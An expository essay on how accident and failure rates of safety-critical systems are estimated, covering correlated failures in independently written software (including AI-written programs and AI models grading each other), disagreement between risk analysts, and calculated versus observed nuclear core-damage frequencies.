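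Programs by separate teams should do better, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much better. They imagined the whole population of programs that teams might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of those programs that get it wrong, so a high θ marks a hard input. If two programs come from the population at random, they both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the programs will meet,

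P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than that, even if the teams never speak to each other.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Suppose each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another, and the two sets are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, because they are always tossed under the same conditions as each other.

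The effect can be much larger with software. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, but 10% of programs fail on the hardest one in 100,000 inputs. An average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A developer would need 17 programs to get the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

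Adding programs can make a system worse. If 60% of teams would get some input wrong, a vote among many programs is more likely to give the wrong answer on that input than a single program is. If programs failed independently, voting would always help as long as the average program was right more than half the time.

The formula gives an average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may fail together less often. Two programs whose faults affect entirely different inputs would never fail together. Developers can try to arrange this by deliberately using different development methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a later extension of the theory, shows that this reduces the probability of joint failure, since an input that is hard under one method may be easy under another. Measuring the reduction, however, raises Butler and Finelli's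 problem again.

The same mathematics applies to the pumps, because two pumps in the same plant share whatever makes that plant better or worse than average. In the US records, plants vary enough that this alone makes double failures about one and a half times as frequent as the square of the industry's average failure probability.

### Accidents missing from the tree

A fault tree can give only the frequency of accidents that somebody thought of. If its other figures are right, adding a missing sequence can only raise the total, so the result is a lower limit on the accident rate. (A failure-free test gives an upper limit.) In the cooling example, one overlooked sequence that happened once in a million years would make the true rate about eight times the calculated one. Other omissions raise the calculated rate. Apostolakis points out that crews often improvise successfully during accidents,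 which PRAs do not model.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems no list of possible accidents can be complete. He developed this idea, now known as Normal Accident Theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Dulac and colleagues summarise it, a system is at risk if its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and if they are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before the operators can respond. Perrow concluded that such systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people should not build them if those accidents would be catastrophic.

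Perrow also argued that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this but find the conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy Perrow considered. Designers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a system or loosen the connections between its parts. Some protections, such as lifeboats, don't require anyone to predict every way a ship might sink. These options are a good answer to the claim that dangerous systems cannot be made safer, but they are less useful for estimating how often accidents will happen.

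Nancy Leveson, one of the three, objects more fundamentally to calculating risk from part failures, because an accident can happen when every part works as designed. Her group's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. Extending the spacecraft's legs during the descent produced spurious signals. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, so no table of failure rates for the parts could have predicted the loss, and a second copy of the software would have done the same thing. Dulac and colleagues trace most software-related accidents to mistakes of this kind about what the software should do.

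An analyst who had thought of the leg signals could have put them in a fault tree, so the dispute is partly about whether PRA helps analysts think of such things. Leveson and her colleagues believe that analysts who look for chains of failures will tend to miss harmful interactions between parts that haven't failed. Apostolakis replies that PRA makes analysts more likely to notice complex interactions, because they examine thousands of sequences with several failures each.

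He has some evidence. An earlier review of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units had identified 313 hazardous scenarios and put 106 of them on a critical list. A PRA then found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the vehicle or crew, and two of those 20 were not on the list. At a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, a PRA done during construction found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. The engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock. In both cases PRA found dangers that other methods had missed, but neither case shows how many dangers PRA failed to find.

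Apostolakis also lists what PRA handles badly or not at all. It is weak on operators who make an accident worse by doing the wrong thing. It leaves out the effect of an organisation's safety culture, and may never include it. It also has trouble with design and manufacturing errors, particularly in equipment that has to work in the extreme conditions of an accident. Software is another gap. Apostolakis praises PRA analysts for not using software failure rates that rest on dubious assumptions, and leaves software to older methods such as extensive testing. This is honest, but the calculated risk of a plant under software control may then contain no realistic figure for the software.

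For these reasons, Apostolakis wants decisions to be "risk-informed" and not "risk-based", meaning that engineers keep their traditional safety margins and backups and use PRA to see which dangers deserve attention. He says that experienced analysts care more about the leading scenarios and the uncertainties than about the final number, and grow more suspicious as that number gets smaller. On this view, a PRA can be very useful even if its total is wrong, but that is little help to anyone who needs the total itself.

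### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof of a program shows mathematically that the program meets its specification for every possible input. One proof can cover more inputs than anyone could ever test. If a proof shows that a controller can never open two particular valves at once, the analyst can remove that event from the fault tree.

A proof that a program meets its specification applies to a mathematical model made up of the program, the specification and some assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The Mars Polar Lander's software did what its engineers had been told it should do, so such a proof would have succeeded and the spacecraft would still have crashed.

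The assumptions about the machine can be wrong too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a bug that went unnoticed for nine years in Java's standard search routine. The routine added two positions in a list, and in a very large list the sum was too big for the space the computer had set aside for it. A proof that treated the positions as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, would have missed the bug. Ord and colleagues also mention the 3 to 5 million faulty Intel Pentium processors of 1993, which could make arithmetic errors even when running a correct program.

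A proof therefore gives no failure rate for the real system. It moves the uncertainty from the program to the specification and the assumptions, and somebody still has to judge how likely those are to be right. Butler and Finelli observe that formal proof can be compared with several voting programs only at low and moderate reliability, where there are failures to count. Experiments therefore cannot settle whether proof is the better approach for the most critical software.

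### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord and colleagues, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were interested in catastrophes with extremely low calculated probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, it has given only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

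P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the risk of catastrophe as about one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Because almost all of the total comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, a more precise version of the same calculation would barely change it.

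Ord and colleagues collected evidence that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the cases that researchers have checked. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

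The paper's main case was the safety of particle accelerators. A 1999 analysis considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State could produce "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. It put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated risk, although most errors would not hide a real risk of catastrophe.

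The safety case for RHIC had a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars that cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody could survive to observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

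Some later estimates were far lower. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a black-hole disaster. When the probability is that low, the first half of the formula is effectively zero, and the risk depends entirely on whether the physics and the modelling are right.

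A second argument for safety can reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues commend the LHC's black-hole analysis, which Mangano co-wrote, for having several layers of argument: that black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so behave differently, and that the long lives of certain dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But the same multiplication caused trouble with the three voting programs, and physicists who share training and theories may also share a mistake.

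One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could lower the probability of disaster as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when the calculated probability is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. They also accept that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure was one in a million, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million.

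The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows it. They calculated that for the LHC it would have to be below 0.15%, given a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, a world population of 6.5 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. They thought anyone who assumed a figure that low needed to give reasons. A critic could answer that when a proof of safety fails, people only go back to the probability they assumed before reading it, which might be very small for an event with no known mechanism.

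The argument therefore does not show that the LHC was dangerous, or that any particular catastrophe is likely. It also does not make every small probability suspect, since Ord and colleagues note that lottery operators correctly calculate odds of less than one in a million. The argument matters little when the calculated risk is substantial, because a flaw that adds 0.001 percentage points barely changes a 10% risk but doubles a risk of 0.001%.

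For ordinary machines, past operation can put an upper limit on the unknown term. If similar plants have run for 3,000 plant-years without a certain accident, the rule of three suggests that its rate is below 1 in 1,000 per year, however bad the model is. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong then adds at most about one in a million per year. That is more than seven times the corrected figure for the imaginary cooling plant. A plant of a completely new design would have no such record.

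## Experiments on independence and on agreement between analysts

A clear-box calculation for a system with backups depends on how often the backups fail together, and on which accidents and failure rates the analyst chooses to use. To study joint failures, researchers have had programmers separately write versions of the same program, then counted how often the versions failed together. To study the analyst's influence, they have had separate teams model the same plant and compare their figures.

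### Twenty-seven programs for one job

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using separately written programs in pairs. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. People widely assumed that such programs would fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to test this assumption.

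Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check 15 mostly geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set might have filtered out shared mistakes.

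All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any result differed from that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The inputs represented unusual radar events. If such an event came every ten minutes, a million would equal about 20 years of use.

The programs were reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of the inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

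The students' shared classes don't explain why their programs failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program but only eight joint failures, so programs with the same fault may rarely fail together.

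### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method of voting among separately written programs, attacked the experiment, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics thought that the students had worked too casually, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing first, and that the 200 cases only checked that the programs were fit for the experiment. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. There was also no evidence that more testing would remove shared faults in particular, and people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people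 who write programs.

The critics also had a rival result from a UCLA study of six flight-control programs. The developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. But a voter compares the programs' outputs, and Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults could make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no statistical test of whether its programs failed together, so its count of identical faults did not contradict Knight and Leveson's finding.

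Critics also complained that the job was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer specification prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. The critics' general point about size was stronger, because the students' programs ran to between 327 and 1,004 lines, while a large system may have millions. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications.

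The best answer to the critics came from a second experiment, in which a group led by NASA tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. The programs were written at four universities using a development method close to UCLA's. The group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Voting reduced failures even though the test rejected independence. A majority vote among three of the 27 programs failed on about 0.00004 of the inputs on average, nearly 20 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed over 600 times less often than a single program. An engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the programs' failure rates would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

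### Why no experiment can confirm independence

Knight and Leveson had almost 19,000 failures to analyse across all the programs. Butler and Finelli point out that any such experiment needs plenty of failures, and that the programs must also fail together often enough for joint failures to be observed.

An experiment on unreliable programs can therefore show whether they fail independently. No experiment can confirm independence for ultra-reliable programs, because, as in the earlier voting example, they could run for a century without a joint failure and still be far from independent. Strictly, experiments can't refute independence for such programs either, and Knight and Leveson's programs were far less reliable. But multiplying the failure rates of ultra-reliable programs assumes independence, which proved false when it was tested on less reliable ones.

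### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents can now write dozens of versions of a program for much less than it costs to hire 27 programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They asked each of 23 AI models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma, to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

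Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Programs generated by different companies' models also often failed on identical inputs.

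Most of the trouble came from two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the programs sometimes wrongly reported that the points would not fit.

Voting also reduced failures among the AI programs, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting helped more with the students' programs, which failed about 700 times per million inputs individually but only about 40 times in a vote among three.

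Twenty-seven of the 48 AI programs never failed, so the experiment gives no information about whether those 27 would fail together. As coding agents improve, more of their programs will get through such experiments without failing, and Butler and Finelli's objection will apply to those too. Checking whether the programs look different does not help either, because very different code can fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 programming problems, therefore measures differences in the code separately from differences in when it fails.

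### When one model checks another

Developers often use one AI model to check another's answers, which works well only if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so, using two sets of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

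Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. In the 71-model set, each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. In the other set, where most questions had ten options, random choice would produce agreement 12.7% of the time, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

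Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same base. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and bases. The two best models available may therefore be less independent than they seem, even if they come from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so two unrelated students would also agree more than a third of the time. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. These mistakes could explain part of the increase among accurate models. But a shared error does the same harm to someone relying on a second model to catch mistakes, whether it comes from shared training or from a tempting question.

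Suppose (with invented figures) that two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, they will give the same wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions, and comparing their answers will expose about 97% of the first model's mistakes. But if the same questions are hard for both, they might both be wrong on 5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They would then give the same wrong answer on 3% of all questions, and the comparison would expose only 70% of the first model's mistakes.

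Kim and colleagues also examined what happens when one model's answers replace the answer key, as when a developer uses a model to grade others. The error in the grade is

Judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the judge is wrong and the other model is right)

Kim and colleagues found that the judge scored models weaker than itself too high, especially those from its own company, and scored stronger models too low. A developer who uses an older model to grade a better one will tend to underrate the better model overall and still miss the errors that the two share. Kim and colleagues recommend correcting for this separately for each pair of models, using questions with known answers.

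### Different analysts, same plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a series of exercises to see how far analysts' results agreed. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) covers four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences. In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the backup water supply to the steam generators at the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). The human-error exercise drew fifteen teams from eleven countries. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) lists industry, electricity companies and licensing bodies among the groups they represented.

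Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) recall in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that, in the exercise on system reliability, the range of error each team gave for its own result was significantly narrower than the range of results across teams. The analysts were too confident, and a reader could not have discovered this from one team's report alone.

Lauridsen and colleagues themselves studied ASSURANCE, a later exercise that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams analysed the same ammonia plant. They came from research institutes, a university, the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas and Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The plant could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one tank and 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones, with deliveries by ship, truck and pipeline. All the teams had the same documents, a visit to the site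 and answers to each other's questions.

Six of the teams estimated how often each accident on a shared list would happen. Their estimates for some accidents differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The organisers then fixed several assumptions, such as the length of each pipe, the hours it was in use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | With common assumptions |
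|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams disagreed about the 10-inch pipe mostly because they had different ideas of what they were supposed to calculate. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year and expected a break once in 50 million years. Another assumed 8,000 hours and included damage from outside impacts, which dominated its estimate of one break in 2,500 years. The teams considered different lengths of pipe, from 10 to 900 metres. Their estimates also differed because they chose different failure databases, took different figures from the same database, and disagreed about whether a "pipe" included its valves and flanges.

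Lauridsen and colleagues say that common assumptions reduced the spread to a factor of roughly 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. Their figures also show much wider gaps for the ship's arm and the truck's tank. The gap for the tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

A more thorough model can reduce agreement between analysts, as it did for the truck's unloading arm. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Only the first had published failure data, so the team had to guess the other three, and the guesses dominated its result. The other teams' estimates differed by a factor of only 40. But trucks sometimes move while connected, so this team's outlying estimate may have come from the more complete model.

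The teams also disagreed about consequences. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed damage to 40% of the roof. For a rupture of a ship's tank, estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. This was partly because the teams' estimates of how much ammonia spilled on water would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

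The teams would have given a planner very different advice about where people could safely live. For a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, their estimates of the danger zone's average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. All the teams that calculated the risk of accidents with many deaths found it was above the Dutch limit, but the organisers had deliberately placed an unrealistically large population near the plant.

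### What agreement between teams is worth

The six teams agreed more on which accidents were likely than on how likely they were. Four of them ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent accident, and all six put rupture of a truck's tank last or nearly last. This supports Apostolakis's view that a risk analysis can be useful for setting priorities even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong.

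The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required instead of calculating probabilities. It ranked accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely and those involving the ship's arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, which counts safety barriers without accounting for how often each one fails.

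The gap between two estimates of the same rate sets a minimum for the error in the worse one. If they differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 120 or more. Agreement between estimates does not limit their error, because analysts can share mistakes, as programmers do. Two of the teams gave exactly the same rate for the ship's unloading arm, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, but both had multiplied eight deliveries a year by the same failure probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per delivery, so their results are closer to one estimate than to two.

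The close agreement on the 10-inch pipe has a similar explanation. Most of the teams started from roughly the same published rate, about one break a year in ten million metres of pipe, so they were bound to get similar answers once they agreed on the length. Their agreement shows that different analysts can repeat the calculation, but if the published rate is wrong for ammonia pipes, the estimates based on it are wrong too. At that rate, ten metres of pipe would break about once in a million years, so only the pooled records of very many plants could reveal the mistake.

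## Nuclear reactors, where calculated and counted rates can be compared

Power reactors are one of the few cases in which analysts have calculated an accident rate and enough machines have since run long enough to check it. By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and a handful had suffered serious fuel damage. The expected number of such accidents per reactor-year is called the core damage frequency. People have argued since the 1970s about whether the calculated frequencies are far too low.

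### The Reactor Safety Study

The first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed it, and it took 60 people three years. They had to calculate the risk because the operating record was short. US commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record shows only that meltdowns happen less than once in about 67 reactor-years.

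Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to work out how likely each safety system was to fail, from data on pumps, pipes, valves and human errors. They added up the probabilities of the accidents that melted the core and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The US expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, so the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 each year. The team thought its probabilities were right to within a factor of about five either way.

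By these calculations, most meltdowns would kill nobody in the short term. The team estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. The executive summary featured such comparisons prominently. The team accepted that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much.

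### The Lewis review

The study drew heavy criticism, some of it from Congress, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the study's method but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, because the data were often inadequate, nobody could quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable. Lewis agreed with an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

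On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It still let its staff use PRA to compare accident sequences or designs, but told them not to use it to estimate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data. Anyone who quoted the study's overall results also had to mention that estimates "well below the values set by experience" were hard to trust.

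Some in the industry thought the reviewers had been too harsh. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc. estimated that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. But the company agreed that the uncertainty range was much too narrow, by a factor of 13.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a small opening, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks could contribute more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried most designers, and that human error mattered a great deal. The study had been right about what kind of accident to worry about, but one accident was not enough to tell whether it had also been right about how often to expect one.

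### Raju's test

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima after a tsunami in 2011, which gave critics more accidents to count. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), the physicist Suvrat Raju compared the world's accident record with the figures that reactor vendors were quoting in India. He listed eight commercial reactors that had suffered core damage by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and the three at Fukushima. Total operating experience was 15,247 reactor-years, so the observed rate was about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one accident per 1,900 reactor-years.

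The French company Areva had calculated 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ for its new EPR reactor, and the American company Westinghouse 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000. Indian officials gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. The observed rate was therefore about 700 to 5,000 times the calculated rates.

Raju then asked how probable it was that the true rate was as low as the vendors' figures. Like Littlewood and Strigini, he began by treating all rates as equally likely. If n accidents have happened in T reactor-years, and λ is a claimed rate so low that λT is much smaller than 1, the result is approximately

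P(true rate is below λ) = (λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

At the EPR's calculated rate, the world's reactors should have had about 0.011 accidents in their entire operating history. To favour the industry, Raju counted Fukushima as one accident, which reduced the accident count n from eight to six. The formula still gave a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the EPR's rate and 4 × 10⁻²⁴ for the Kudankulam figure.

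Raju considers it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contributed to the reactor-years. That is a good reason to count three when estimating the average rate per reactor. But one is the better count for judging how strong the evidence is, because the formula assumes that accidents are independent and the same tsunami caused all three. The tsunami also flooded the four-reactor Fukushima Daini plant, about 10 km to the south, which avoided an accident partly because one of its external power lines survived. If that line had failed, a single tsunami might have added seven reactors to the count.

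Sources disagree about which accidents belong on the list. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts only five true core-damage accidents at commercial plants. It excludes the three at Saint-Laurent and Greifswald because they damaged less than 1% of each core. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) leaves out the same three, counts Fukushima once and adds a British accident from 1967. That makes four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, or one in 3,700, with a 95% range from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

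These choices change the rate by a factor of two or three, far less than the gap Raju found. The world's reactors as a group were certainly not as safe as the EPR's calculated rate would imply. Even counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, a fleet with that rate would have had about a 1 in 5 million chance of three or more accidents.

Raju also points to the vendors' resistance to an Indian law that could make them pay part of the cost of an accident. At an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ a year, insuring a reactor for the full amount that the law allowed would cost only about 2,500 rupees a year. Raju concludes that the companies don't believe their own figures. That may well be true, but a company that did believe them might still refuse a small chance of ruin, especially if a future government could raise the liability limit.

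### Twelve generators and one wave

Raju uses Fukushima's backup generators to show how a calculated rate can be so wrong. The site had 13, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹.

No competent analyst would do that calculation now, because PRAs include terms for common-cause failures. But a term based on past generator failures would also have given the wrong answer, because most of those failures have nothing to do with floods. The analyst needed to know how often a wave would come over the sea wall and what it would reach. The 1975 NRC study had considered tsunamis but treated the risk as negligible because coastal plants had to be designed for the largest expected wave.

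In 1999, a combination of tide and high winds partly flooded the Blayais plant in France and damaged some of its safety equipment. Wheatley and colleagues list this as a forerunner of Fukushima. The design rules for French plants were changed after the flood.

### The regulator's reply

In 2013 George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started a project to answer complaints that PRA gave much lower accident rates than the worldwide record did and that it had not predicted Fukushima. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) published the resulting questions and answers in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*.

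Several published estimates based on counting ranged from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The highest was for boiling-water reactors with two early types of containment, with Fukushima counted as three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years. The lowest was for US reactors at inland sites.

Siu and colleagues object that all such estimates assume exchangeability, which here means that every reactor in the group has the same design and operating conditions, and that nothing changes over time. They think this assumption is plainly false. Plants differ in their cooling systems, their operating procedures, the number and position of their generators, and the floods and earthquakes they may face. PRAs of US boiling-water reactors alone give core damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, a 20-fold range. Owners have also made many safety improvements, some after accidents and some to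 fix weaknesses found in PRAs.

The 20-fold range is weak evidence here because it comes from PRA, the method in dispute. But it is clear without PRA that Chernobyl's design was unlike American ones and that a plant in Kansas will not face a tsunami. Some evidence of improvement also doesn't depend on PRA. Using a list of 99 accidents of all sizes, Rose and Sweeting estimate that the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. Most of those accidents were minor, and a shorter list from a newspaper showed no clear trend after the early years. A fall by a factor of two or three is still believable, but it is far too small to explain a several-hundredfold gap.

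### Comparing like with like

Raju compares old reactors with calculations for new ones. Siu and colleagues make a fairer comparison possible by collecting recent PRA results for 61 operating US reactors, including the contributions from fires, floods and earthquakes.

| Figure | Core damage per reactor-year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, world (Raju) | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,900 reactor-years |
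| Counted, world (Rose and Sweeting) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Counted, US only | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,840 |
| Calculated, operating US reactors, average | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| Calculated, operating US reactors, range | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 250,000 to 10,000 |
| Calculated, new designs | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 million to 500,000 |

For operating reactors, the counted and calculated rates differ by a factor of only about 5 to 10. The average calculated rate equals the 1975 figure, but Siu and colleagues call this largely a coincidence, since the earlier study did not quantify the risk from fires or earthquakes. Some older PRAs produced rates as high as the counted one. Rose and Sweeting report that average results from an NRC study of five plants in 1990 and an earlier German study ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the top of that range is above their own counted rate.

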